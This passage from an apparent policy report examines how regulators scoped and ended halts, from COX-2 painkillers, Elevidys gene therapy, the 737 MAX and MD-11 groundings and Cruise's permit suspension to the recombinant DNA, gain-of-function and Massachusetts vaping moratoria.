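Comparisons with the older drugs gave the theory no more support. Celebrex did no worse than ibuprofen and diclofenac in a trial of about 8,000 patients, and in another of about 7,100 the risk on etoricoxib, an experimental COX-2 inhibitor, was only 1.07 times that on diclofenac. The largest trial, with about 18,000 patients, shows how noisy such comparisons can be. It compared another experimental COX-2 inhibitor, lumiracoxib, with naproxen in one sub-study and with ibuprofen in the other. Patients on lumiracoxib had 1.1 events per 100 patient-years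 in the first sub-study and 0.58 in the second, so the drug looked worse than naproxen and better than ibuprofen, although the rates for those two drugs were almost the same. Only Vioxx, at twice the dose used in Merck's placebo trial, clearly did worse than an older drug.

Jenkins and Seligman responded by proposing to treat the cardiovascular risk as a class effect of all NSAIDs, including the older ones, until better trials showed otherwise. COX-2 inhibitors were riskier than a placebo, and large trials had not shown a clear difference in risk between them and some older NSAIDs, so at least some of the older drugs were probably risky too. Decades of use offered little reassurance, because heart attacks are so common that nobody would notice a small increase from doctors' individual reports.

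They recommended a prominent "boxed" warning on all prescription NSAIDs and a rule against using them straight after bypass surgery, but did not propose to halt the class. One aim was to prevent patients from switching from a COX-2 inhibitor to an older drug in the mistaken belief that this avoided the risk. Aspirin was exempt because long trials had shown that it reduces cardiovascular risk in some patients. NSAIDs sold without a prescription stayed on sale with fuller labels, since people take them in low doses for short periods.

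Bextra's risk to the heart would not have been enough to remove it, because no data showed that the risk was greater than with other NSAIDs. But Bextra also caused rare, life-threatening skin reactions, apparently more often than the other COX-2 inhibitors did. The FDA had received seven reports of deaths from these reactions, and doctors couldn't predict which patients would have them. Bextra had no proven advantage to offset this risk, and more than 20 other NSAIDs were available. The advisers had voted 17–13, with two abstentions, that Bextra's benefits justified keeping it on the market, and the practicing rheumatologists among them strongly favored leaving the choice to doctors and patients. The FDA asked Pfizer to withdraw Bextra anyway, and Pfizer did. Celebrex, which the advisers had backed 31–1, stayed on the market. The advisers also narrowly supported Vioxx, but Merck never brought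 it back.

These votes were less independent than they looked. According to Managed Healthcare Executive, the New York Times found that ten of the voting advisers had recently consulted for makers of the three drugs. Their ten votes could easily have decided the result for Bextra.

European regulators reached a similar view of the class in 2006. They could not rule out a small increase in the risk of clots from NSAIDs generally, especially with high doses and long use, according to EMA's *Assessment report for Non-Steroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs (NSAIDs) and cardiovascular risk* (2012). In 2014 the FDA took the question back to its advisers with a large meta-analysis of randomized trials, included in FDA's *Nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs and cardiovascular thrombotic risk* (2014). Jenkins and Seligman had also called for a long trial of Celebrex against older NSAIDs. That trial found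 in 2016 that Celebrex at moderate doses was no worse for the heart than naproxen or ibuprofen, though many participants had stopped taking their pills, which makes any real difference harder to detect. Even so, the result supports the decision to keep Celebrex on the market, because a halt on all COX-2 inhibitors would have moved patients to drugs that were probably about as risky.

### Elevidys, 2025

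Elevidys treats Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited muscle-wasting disease. In a single infusion, a virus called AAVrh74 (the vector) delivers a gene for a shortened version of a muscle protein that patients lack. Patients can't stop the treatment once they have had the infusion, so a halt protects only those who are still waiting for it.

By June 2025 two boys who could not walk had died of acute liver failure after receiving Elevidys. Its manufacturer, Sarepta, stopped US shipments for other patients who could not walk. Then a patient died in a trial of SRP-9004, a Sarepta therapy that uses the same vector as Elevidys but treats another disease, limb-girdle muscular dystrophy. On July 18 the FDA announced a clinical hold on Sarepta's limb-girdle trials. CGTLive reported that these included trials of a third therapy, SRP-9003. The agency also asked Sarepta to stop shipping Elevidys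 to anyone, and it revoked the vector's "platform technology designation".

The FDA gives this designation to a technology that a company can use in several drugs, so that the company can draw on data from one drug when it applies for approval of the next. AAVrh74 had received its designation on June 2, less than seven weeks earlier, according to TheFly. After the deaths, the agency no longer thought there was enough evidence that more than one drug could use the vector without an adverse effect on safety. The designation assumes that results from one drug are informative about another, and this presumably applies to deaths as well as to good results.

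Sarepta (2025) argued for a narrower halt because SRP-9004 treated a different disease, used a different dose, and came from a different manufacturing process, and because there was no new safety information about Elevidys patients who could walk. The FDA was concerned about the shared vector, and researchers think immune reactions to viral vectors are a major cause of liver damage after gene therapy, as Muscular Dystrophy News' *Sarepta voluntarily halts Elevidys shipments in US after FDA request* explains. The two positions are compatible, since the vector could be the cause while the dose affects who is harmed. Patients who can't walk tend to be older and heavier, and because the dose of Elevidys depends on body weight, they receive more of the vector.

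Sarepta at first refused to stop shipping Elevidys, but paused shipments within days. On July 28 the FDA said that shipments could resume for patients who can walk. Its review had included the death of an 8-year-old boy in Brazil after treatment, and investigators concluded that Elevidys did not cause it, according to AABB's *Sarepta Resumes Select Gene Therapy Shipments Following FDA Recommendation* (2025).

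The other restrictions lasted longer. In November the FDA (2025) narrowed the license to exclude patients who can't walk and added a boxed warning about liver failure. It also required Sarepta to follow 200 treated patients for at least a year. The hold on SRP-9003 was still in place in October 2025, when BioSpace's *Sarepta's Not Done With Gene Therapy Yet* described the company's hopes of seeking approval.

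Elevidys remained on the market in August 2026 for patients aged four and over who can walk. That month the FDA approved a label that includes a test doctors use to select patients, which detects antibodies against the vector. Elevidys brought in $98.1 million in the second quarter, and Sarepta (2026) blamed the narrower label for a fall in sales.

The company is also testing whether sirolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system, can protect the liver in about 25 patients who can't walk. It expects 12-week results in early 2027. Good results would support the theory that the immune system's reaction to the vector causes the damage, but they wouldn't establish that the treatment is safe. Even if none of the patients had liver failure, the true rate could be as high as about 11% at the usual 95% confidence level.

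It is too early to judge the hold on the limb-girdle trials, because nobody has yet confirmed that the vector caused all three deaths. It now looks unnecessary to have stopped shipments for patients who can walk, but that part of the halt lasted only about a week.

### What widened and narrowed the halts

| Case | What stopped | What continued | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retroviral vectors | About 30 trials in blood stem cells | Retroviral trials in other cells | About three months |
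| Nerve growth factor antibodies | Most trials of three antibodies | Studies in terminal cancer | Nearly five years for tanezumab |
| COX-2 inhibitors | Sales of Vioxx and Bextra | Sales of Celebrex and older NSAIDs, with warnings | Permanent |
| Elevidys and related therapies | Limb-girdle trials and Elevidys shipments | Shipments for patients who can walk, after July 28, 2025 | About a week for patients who can walk; no end yet for those who can't |

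The FDA widened its halts on experimental treatments after one more patient came to harm. In one case a second child developed leukemia, in another a back-pain patient had bone die in the hip, and in a third a patient died in a trial of a related therapy. None of these cases proved that the products shared a cause of harm, but the agency could act on suspicion because a clinical hold doesn't require proof of danger.

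The FDA was much more cautious about halting a whole class of drugs already on sale. It halted retroviral gene therapies after two cases of leukemia but only required a warning for NSAIDs, even though the evidence that they shared a risk came from trials in tens of thousands of people. Large numbers of people relied on NSAIDs for chronic pain, and the more of these drugs the FDA halted, the fewer alternatives they would have. Giving up Bextra was reasonable because 20 other NSAIDs were available, but halting the whole class would have removed those too.

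When regulators narrowed a halt, they often limited it to certain patients rather than certain products. They considered how badly patients needed the treatment, as with terminal cancer, and whether the problem had occurred in a particular group, as with the Elevidys patients who could walk. They also looked for circumstances that doctors could control, such as high doses or a second painkiller taken alongside the first. Even for Bextra, Jenkins and Seligman said that if Pfizer proposed it, the FDA should consider letting patients who believed the drug was their best option get it under an investigational new drug application.

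## How do transport regulators choose what to ground?

Aviation regulators can usually identify which products share a hazard more easily than drug regulators, who often have to guess. A manufacturer builds hundreds or thousands of airliners to one approved design, so a weakness in the design is likely to be present in every copy.

An airworthiness directive is a legally binding US safety rule about a particular kind of aircraft, engine, propeller or appliance. Under the eCFR's *Airworthiness Directives*, the FAA issues one when it finds that an unsafe condition exists in a product and is likely to exist or develop in other products of the same type design, so a fault confined to one aircraft doesn't qualify.

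Most directives let aircraft keep flying as long as their owners inspect or replace a part within a certain number of flights or months. A directive becomes a grounding when it requires the work before the next flight. An owner who ignores a directive breaks the law again with every flight. Owners can propose a different fix, which the FAA may approve if it is safe enough, and they can usually get permission to fly an aircraft to a repair base.

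### Type certificates

A type certificate is the FAA's approval of a design. According to CustomsMobile's *Type certificate*, which reproduces the regulation, it includes the type design, the operating limitations, a data sheet and the rules the FAA checked the design against. The type design consists mainly of the drawings, specifications, materials and manufacturing processes. Each aircraft built to it also has a serial number, its own airworthiness certificate and an entry in a national register. A regulator who names a model in an order therefore knows which aircraft the order covers and who owns them. This is part of why some people want to regulate AI models like aircraft.

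One certificate can cover very different aircraft. The same certificate covers every Boeing 737 since the 1960s, although the latest models have different engines, wings and electronics from the first. Regulators normally ground particular models or configurations within a certificate rather than every aircraft it covers.

The FAA can also suspend the certificate itself. It did so in June 1979, after the left engine of an American Airlines DC-10 and the pylon attaching it to the wing came off during takeoff from Chicago. The crash killed 273 people, and the suspension grounded US DC-10s for about five weeks.

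### The 737 MAX, 2019–2020

On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air 737-8 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board. Like all 737 MAX aircraft, it had new software called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On November 7 the FAA issued an emergency directive warning that a faulty sensor could send the plane into a dive, as Business Jet Traveler reported. The directive required airlines to add instructions for pilots to the flight manual but didn't ground the 737 MAX.

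That December, FAA staff estimated that MCAS would cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it. The FAA treated the instructions to pilots as an adequate stopgap while Boeing rewrote the software. A congressional committee published the estimate a year later.

On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people on board. China grounded the MAX the next day. The FAA, in its *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2019), told other regulators that it had sent staff to support the investigation, but it continued to vouch for the plane's safety. The European Union grounded the plane on March 12, Canada on the morning of March 13, and the FAA that afternoon.

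The regulators disagreed about how much evidence they needed. For most, it was enough that two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft had crashed within five months, both shortly after takeoff. The FAA wanted a physical link between the crashes, and got one on March 13, when investigators found evidence in the wreckage of how the aircraft had been configured just after takeoff. The Department of Transportation's *Statement On The Temporary Grounding Of Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2019) also cites newly refined satellite data showing the flight path.

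In hindsight, the other regulators were right to ground the MAX, and they had a good argument even without evidence from the wreckage. Fewer than 400 of these aircraft were in service, and two fatal crashes in such a small, new fleet gave the MAX a far worse record than other modern airliners. No MAX crashed during the three days when regulators disagreed, but American passengers were still flying on it.

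The FAA had still not established a common cause on March 13. Its emergency order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), refers only to the "possibility of a shared cause". The agency issued the order under a separate power to respond immediately to a safety emergency, so it didn't have to make the findings that a directive requires. Boeing recommended a grounding the same day, saying it still had full confidence in the plane and wanted to reassure the public.

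Only 737-8s had crashed, but the FAA's order also covered the 737-9 because the two models had nearly identical design features. Older 737s, which didn't have this version of MCAS, kept flying. Aircraft already in the air could finish their flights. The FAA could also permit flights without passengers for storage, repairs or testing, and Boeing would need test flights to develop a fix.

Under the order, the ban would last until the FAA's head decided that the emergency no longer required it. The directive that replaced the order for the existing US fleet in November 2020 set much more specific conditions. Airlines had to install new software that compared readings from two sensors and limited how often and how strongly MCAS could act. They also had to move some wiring, test the sensors, revise the flight manual and make a test flight without passengers. They could return each aircraft to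 service once they had finished this work on it.

### The 737-9 door plugs, January 2024

On January 5, 2024, a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737-9 about 15,000 feet above Oregon, but nobody died. The panel was a door plug, which fills an opening where planes with more seats need an extra emergency exit. The next day the FAA issued an emergency directive grounding 737-9s with door plugs, about 171 aircraft worldwide. 737-9s with a working exit door in the same place could keep flying. The European regulator also adopted the directive, although no airline in its member states flew the affected configuration.

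The FAA acted after a single accident, before it knew the cause. Within days, Alaska and United found loose hardware on other aircraft, which suggested a shared fault. In February the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates crashes, reported that four bolts meant to hold the plug in place had been missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug to allow a repair to nearby rivets, and apparently nobody had put the bolts back.

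This was a manufacturing mistake, and the design itself may have been sound. The older 737-900ER has the same kind of plug and had flown about 11 million hours without a similar problem. The FAA recommended that airlines inspect the plugs on those aircraft, but didn't ground them. It therefore didn't treat a shared part as enough reason to ground a model when a long safety record suggested that the part worked.

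The grounding lasted about three weeks. On January 24 the FAA approved a procedure for inspecting the bolts, tracks and fittings, tightening the fasteners and repairing any damage. Alaska began flying the planes again two days later.

Inspections could find badly assembled aircraft, but they couldn't stop the factory from producing more. The FAA therefore also restricted the firm, limiting Boeing's production of the 737 MAX to 38 aircraft a month. It raised the limit to 42 in October 2025.

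The FAA also restricted Boeing by taking over the issuing of airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft in 2019 and new 787s in 2022, work that Boeing normally did on its behalf. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue some of the certificates again, alternating weeks with the agency's own staff. Boeing's and the FAA's findings on production quality were comparable over the next eight months, and the FAA returned the responsibility to Boeing from July 20, 2026 (FAA, 2026). This was an unusually good way to end a restriction, because the FAA could compare Boeing's work with its own on the same production lines.

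### The MD-11 and DC-10, 2025–2026

On November 4, 2025, a UPS MD-11 cargo plane lost its left engine and pylon while taking off from Louisville, Kentucky. The crash killed the three crew members and 12 people on the ground. Four days later, the FAA grounded MD-11s until operators had inspected and repaired them using a method it approved. On November 14, it extended the grounding to the DC-10 and the MD-10, a modernized DC-10, because their pylons had a similar design. The wider directive, *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2025), affected 167 US aircraft.

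Nobody yet knew why the engine had come off, but the FAA could still meet the legal test because the unsafe condition was that an engine could detach, whatever the reason. The extension also covered only aircraft under a single type certificate, which includes the DC-10, MD-10 and MD-11.

The grounding covered some unusual aircraft. ch-aviation, an airline data service, lists four DC-10s that 10 Tanker Air Carrier uses to fight wildfires and an MD-10 that the charity Orbis uses as a flying eye hospital. A cargo airline can move parcels to another plane, but these operators would have had trouble finding a substitute.

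The evidence for a shared fault grew stronger after the grounding. Investigators traced the problem to a bearing in the rear mount that joins the pylon to the wing. The bearing's outer ring had split in two, and fatigue cracks covered about 75% of the broken surface, according to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update*. The cracks had started at a groove in the ring. UPS inspected its other 26 MD-11s and found the same condition on three, Air Data News reported.

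In 2011 Boeing told operators in a service letter that four of these bearings had failed on three aircraft, each time starting at the groove. It had concluded that such a failure would not endanger a flight. Boeing offered a redesigned bearing without the groove, but recommended it only when an existing bearing needed replacing, and operators could still install the old kind instead. Inspections were normally 60 months apart.

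Unlike directives, service letters are advisory. An NTSB investigator told a hearing in May 2026 that UPS had reviewed Boeing's letters and decided no further action was required (Insurance Journal, 2026). UPS engineering officials said the documents had not described the fault as a safety risk or explained how much damage it could do. According to AVweb's *NTSB*, a report on the hearing, Boeing had formally reviewed only two of nine earlier reports of similar failures.

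The FAA can make a manufacturer's service document compulsory by including it in a directive. If it had required the redesigned bearing in 2011, operators could have installed it during scheduled maintenance, and a grounding might not have been necessary. The case for requiring it was weaker then because none of the known failures had caused a crash. Still, replacing the part over several years would have disrupted airlines much less than grounding three families of aircraft overnight.

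The MD-11 grounding lasted six months. In May 2026 the FAA approved Boeing's procedure for returning the aircraft to service, which required operators to replace the bearing first. According to Kulisch's *FAA clears grounded MD-11s for return to service*, FedEx removed pylons from planes parked around the world and sent them to its maintenance bases in Memphis and Indianapolis. FedEx resumed commercial MD-11 flights on May 10, and Western Global, another cargo airline, did so later. UPS retired its MD-11s rather than repair them.

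In a letter, Kentucky congressman Morgan McGarvey had asked the FAA to ground the MD-11 permanently, citing the plane's structural deficiencies and declining use. Declining use makes a ban less disruptive, but FedEx still wanted the aircraft because cargo demand was rising. A known fault in a replaceable part is also a poor reason for a permanent ban.

FedEx had most of its 29 MD-11s back in service by September 30. It plans to retire them by 2032 and has ordered 16 new Boeing freighters, according to BNN Bloomberg's *FedEx orders 16 Boeing cargo jets ahead of MD-11 retirement* (2026). In late November one of its MD-11s ran off the end of a runway in Miami, and the NTSB is investigating.

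The DC-10's status is less clear, because the FAA's announcement in May mentioned only the MD-11. *Retired KC-10A Starts New Life After Boneyard* (Daleo, 2026) reports that a KC-10A, a former military tanker based on the DC-10, flew from Arizona to San Antonio in October. The directive covers the KC-10A, but one flight doesn't establish that the whole family is back in service, since the FAA can permit individual flights to a repair base.

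### Cruise, October 2023

The United States has no type certificates for cars. Manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal standards. But in California, companies need a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test or operate driverless cars on public roads. In 2023 the two main companies running driverless taxis in San Francisco were Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, and Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company.

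On October 2, 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet while she was trapped underneath.

Cruise showed the DMV a video of the crash the next day. According to the DMV, the video ended when the car first stopped, Cruise didn't mention the dragging, and the DMV learned of it only later, from another agency. The DMV received the full video on October 13. Cruise said it had shown the whole video at the first meeting.

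On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and for public service, with immediate effect and no end date. Its main reasons were that the vehicles were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test cars in California with a safety driver on board. Two days later the company stopped driverless operations across the country.

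The car had a specific, fixable problem. Its software had misclassified the collision and carried out a maneuver that would have been sensible after a minor bump. In November Cruise recalled 950 cars to update the software so that they would stay put after a similar crash. If this had been the only problem, the DMV could have stopped the cars until Cruise installed and tested the update, much as the FAA does with a faulty part.

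The DMV depended on companies for much of what it knew about their cars, including whether a fix worked. If Cruise had left out the worst part of a crash, the DMV had reason to doubt its other safety reports too, and a software update couldn't restore the agency's trust in the company. This justified suspending Cruise's driverless permits rather than one version of its software.

It is hard to tell from the timing whether the crash alone would have led the DMV to suspend the permits. The DMV left them in place for three weeks, but for part of that time it didn't know about the dragging.

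A regulator has to worry about missing information whether a company hides it or merely fails to mention it. Cruise may not have set out to deceive the DMV. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that employees tried to play the full video, had connection problems, and then failed to mention the dragging. The firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, but didn't find that Cruise had deliberately misled them. In November 2024, however, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. That report also left out the dragging.

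Waymo kept running under its own permits when the DMV suspended Cruise. It used different vehicles and software, and the DMV had not accused it of withholding anything. One reason for the suspension was Cruise's lack of candor, which was no evidence about Waymo. The other was that a Cruise car had failed to notice a person underneath it, a weakness Waymo's cars could easily have shared. It would have been reasonable for the DMV to ask Waymo how its cars handled that situation, but not to halt them without some evidence of the same fault.

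Cruise never got its driverless permits back. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024.

### Why narrow halts work in aviation

Aviation regulators can order narrow halts partly because they have records of who owns and operates the aircraft. The FAA sent the MD-11 directive directly to all known US owners and operators. It could also let aircraft return to service one at a time, since a mechanic can check whether a particular plane has a new bearing. Without such records, a regulator would have to halt more than it needed to or trust owners to come forward.

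Regulators and manufacturers also share information about accidents across borders. Indonesia and Ethiopia led the investigations of the two MAX crashes with help from the NTSB, the FAA and Boeing, so American officials could quickly learn what investigators found. Lesser faults get much less attention. The MD-11 bearings failed repeatedly without anyone recognizing the danger, which suggests that the system is better at preventing another crash after one has happened than at preventing the first.

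A narrow halt also needs someone who can provide a fix. McDonnell Douglas, which designed the MD-11, no longer exists, but Boeing took it over in 1997 and became responsible for its designs. If no company had taken on that responsibility, FedEx might have had to scrap sound aircraft because there was no approved fix.

This makes the regulator dependent on the manufacturer, as the DMV was on Cruise. In a January 2021 agreement with federal prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its employees had deceived the FAA about MCAS. The FAA had grounded the MAX but never stopped Boeing's other aircraft from flying. Those aircraft had long safety records that didn't depend on what Boeing told the FAA, and grounding them would have severely disrupted air travel. Cruise had no comparable record, and San Francisco could manage without Cruise's taxis.

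## What happens when a whole field or industry is halted?

An order to halt a field of research has to describe the work it covers, because there is no register of experiments as there is for aircraft. Scientists then have to decide whether their own experiments fit the description. An industry is easier to define, but halting one usually also stops products or plants that don't have the suspected fault.

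### Recombinant DNA, 1974–1976

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from one organism to DNA from another. They copied the combined DNA by putting it into *E. coli*, a bacterium that commonly lives in the human gut and can exchange genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. A toxin gene or part of a tumor virus added this way might spread from the laboratory to the public.

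The biochemist Paul Berg had already given up a plan to put tumor-virus DNA into *E. coli*. He was shocked to find that other scientists were planning the same kind of experiment and asking for plasmids, the small loops of DNA they would need for it, according to Time's *Doomsday*. On July 26, 1974, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter to the journal Science, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment:

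- Making new plasmids that might give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to produce toxins, that those bacteria didn't already have. This included new combinations of resistance to medically useful antibiotics, unless the combination already existed in nature.
- Joining DNA from tumor viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

The moratorium letter was less strict about putting ordinary animal DNA into bacteria. Because many animal cells contain sequences also found in some tumor viruses, the letter advised scientists to weigh such experiments carefully, but didn't ask them to stop. Other work could continue. Berg later said, in DNA Learning Center's *The moratorium letter regarding risky experiments, Paul Berg*, that nobody could claim every conceivable experiment was dangerous, although certain types might be.

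Berg and his colleagues admitted in the letter that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that a halt would delay some worthwhile research. The halt was to last until scientists had assessed the hazards better or found ways to stop the molecules from spreading. The group also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, to set up a committee to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

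The scientists who signed the letter calling for a moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments had no power to punish anyone who ignored it. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes it as the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science and reports that everyone observed it. Nobody was inspecting laboratories, so that report can only mean that no violation came to light. Full compliance is still plausible, because few laboratories could do the work yet, some of the technique's inventors had signed the letter, and the meeting was only months away.

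About 150 scientists, along with some lawyers, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference center in California. They replaced most of the halt with a sliding scale, under which riskier experiments needed stronger containment. Some of the containment was physical, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air. The newer kind was biological, using strains of *E. coli* too weak to survive outside a laboratory. This addressed the hazard that the deferred experiments had in common, because it mattered much less which gene a scientist had put into a bacterium if the bacterium would die outside the laboratory anyway. The meeting still advised against a few experiments, including some with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

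In June 1976 the NIH turned these principles into guidelines, which ended the voluntary halt. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment and prohibited the experiments that seemed most dangerous. Following them was a condition of NIH funding, but they didn't bind private companies.

The gap soon affected efforts to make human insulin in bacteria. In 1978 a Harvard team took its work to Porton Down, a British military laboratory, because the guidelines required the highest level of containment for human DNA. Genentech, a private company in California, succeeded first. Its partners had built the insulin gene from chemicals, a method the guidelines didn't restrict in the same way.

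With hindsight, the halt covered much more than the real hazard. The epidemics that Berg and his colleagues feared never came, and the NIH began to relax its guidelines within a few years. However, the halt did little harm, because most biology research could continue and scientists had to wait only seven months for the Asilomar meeting.

The guidelines have lasted half a century. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed to replace them with a policy that would cover all biohazards and reduce paperwork for low-risk research. The new policy would still apply only to institutions that the agency supports, according to a comparison by NIH (2026).

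### Gain-of-function research, 2014–2017

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. In the controversial kind, researchers make a virus more harmful or easier to catch, partly to learn which natural viruses might cause a pandemic. Akst's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* recounts that two groups enabled the H5N1 bird flu virus to spread through the air between ferrets. Their results made headlines in 2012 and led to a year-long moratorium on H5N1 research.

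In 2014 the US government halted new funding for some gain-of-function research after several accidents in its laboratories. NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* explains that the accidents had made officials reconsider the risks and benefits of funding some of this work. Under the terms published on October 17 (U.S. Government, 2014), agencies would release no new money for projects that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals, or more transmissible among them, by the respiratory route. Scientists could still test natural strains unless the tests were likely to have the same effect. The head of a funding agency could exempt research urgently needed for public health or national security.

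The pause did not cover privately funded work. The government only encouraged privately funded researchers, and those who already had federal money, to stop voluntarily. It also didn't ask anyone to report privately funded projects, so it is hard to tell whether any research moved to private funding.

Many scientists were unsure whether the pause covered their work, as Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research* reported. One problem was the word "mammals" in the pause's definition. MERS doesn't readily infect ordinary mice, so researchers adapt the virus to mice to test vaccines and drugs. That makes it more harmful to a mammal, though not necessarily to people. Francis Collins, the NIH's director, said in 2017 that the pause had initially stopped 21 projects and that the agency had since exempted ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS. Since nearly half the projects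 qualified for an exemption, the original definition was probably too broad.

The pause was also poorly matched to the accidents that prompted it. The accidents of 2014 included a possible exposure of government staff to live anthrax and the discovery of forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. They gave officials a reason to worry about gain-of-function research, because they showed that good laboratories make mistakes, and a mistake with an unusually transmissible virus could be far worse. But neither accident involved such research, and the pause covered three viruses but neither of these pathogens, so it did nothing to prevent more accidents with anthrax.

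Officials planned to end the pause in less than a year, with six months for advice and three for writing a policy, but it lasted more than three years. It would be lifted when the government adopted a new policy, so researchers could do nothing to speed it up, whereas a company under a clinical hold can send in the missing data. The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services introduced a system for reviewing the riskiest proposals one at a time before funding them.

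### The 2025 order

A second, much broader halt is now under way. President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on May 5, 2025, a day before an oversight policy written in 2024 was due to take effect. The order suspended federally funded research that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function". It also gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. In September, Reason (2025) reported that the order's deadlines had passed with no new policy. The new policy came out in July 2026.

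The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) applies to all biological agents, not just three viruses. It permanently bans federal funding for research that aims to produce any of seven outcomes, or has a substantial risk of doing so, if serious harm to society could follow. The outcomes include making an agent more harmful or transmissible, helping it resist treatment, changing which hosts it can infect, and recreating an extinct agent. Purely computational work remains eligible for funding unless it involves certain foreign countries, institutions or people.

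Other research that could lead to one of these outcomes can get funding only after an independent body confirms that it falls outside the ban. The 2025 suspension stays in force until agencies have set up that body and issued guidance. The policy, dated July 20, contains two deadlines for the guidance, one after 120 days (mid-November 2026) and one after 180 days (mid-January 2027). CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* gives the earlier one as the planned start.

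Forty projects that had stopped in 2025 were still on hold in September 2026, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a report on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so it is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic. Perhaps so many tuberculosis projects stopped because resistance to useful drugs is on the list of outcomes. Some suspended antibody studies had no direct connection to a pathogen.

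The same report quotes Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter rules and who welcomed the 2014 pause. He thought the new policy could turn out too lax or too strict because it was so unclear how officials would apply it. The American Society for Microbiology objected more strongly, warning that shutting down such broad categories of research would make it harder to respond to outbreaks.

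Privately funded research remains lawful, and according to the policy, stopping all of it would take new legislation. However, universities that receive federal life-science funding must now report privately funded work of this kind every year. An institution that breaks the rules could lose that funding for up to five years, so many will probably be cautious about private projects too. The reports should also make it easier to see whether researchers are moving to private funders, at least within those universities.

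### Vaping in Massachusetts, 2019

In the summer of 2019, young and otherwise healthy Americans began arriving at hospitals with severe lung damage. All had used e-cigarettes or other vaping devices, which heat a liquid into a vapor. By February 2020, the CDC had counted 2,807 people who had been hospitalized or died, including 68 confirmed deaths, according to the case report *EVALI*.

On September 24, 2019, Governor Charlie Baker of Massachusetts declared a public health emergency, and the state's health commissioner banned the sale of all vaping products for four months. The ban covered both nicotine and THC products (THC is the main intoxicating substance in cannabis). No other state went as far. The ban stopped the main business of 221 vape shops, and a trade association and a shop owner sued.

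Judge Wilkins reviewed the evidence in Massachusetts Superior Court's *Memorandum of Decision and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2019). By mid-October, about 78% of patients with available data had reported using THC, often from street dealers. The case for including nicotine rested largely on patients who said they had used only nicotine. Their share fell from 17% to 10% in about two weeks, almost certainly because investigators were asking better questions. In Wisconsin, investigators later found that five of the eight patients who had at first denied using THC had used it.

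The CDC's advice reflected this difference. The agency told people not to vape THC at all, but only to "consider refraining" from nicotine products. Wilkins also noted that a ban on legal nicotine products might push people toward the black market, where the danger was clearest.

### Vitamin E acetate and the end of the ban

In November the CDC identified vitamin E acetate, an oily substance, as a likely cause of the outbreak. Blount, Karwowski and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation of Bronchoalveolar Lavage Fluid from Patients in an Outbreak*, found it in lung fluid from all 29 patients tested, who came from ten states. *Inhalation Toxicology of Vaping Products and Implications for Pulmonary Health* reports that later tests found it in 48 of 51 patients but in none of the 99 people in a comparison group, which included people who vaped only nicotine.

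Illegal producers were using the substance to dilute cannabis oil. *Characteristics of E-cigarette, or Vaping, Products Used by Patients* found it in illicit products police seized in Minnesota in 2019, but not in the few tested from 2018. That fits the outbreak's sudden start, which ordinary nicotine liquid would not easily explain because it had been on sale for years.

Legal cannabis products in Massachusetts seem to have been free of vitamin E acetate. The state's Cannabis Control Commission tested 91 sets of samples from licensed companies and detected none, according to its *First Amended Quarantine Order Applying to Vaporizer Products with Conditions* (2019). The commission collected the samples in November, months after the outbreak became news, so the results can't rule out earlier contamination. But no patient with a confirmed case in the state had reported buying from a licensed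 dispensary, though six with probable cases had.

The ban therefore stopped many legal sales, while most of the suspected products were already illegal. Officials couldn't have known this in September, when the cause was unknown and patients were dying, so a short ban on everything was defensible. By mid-October the evidence justified treating nicotine and THC differently, but the order included no way to narrow the ban.

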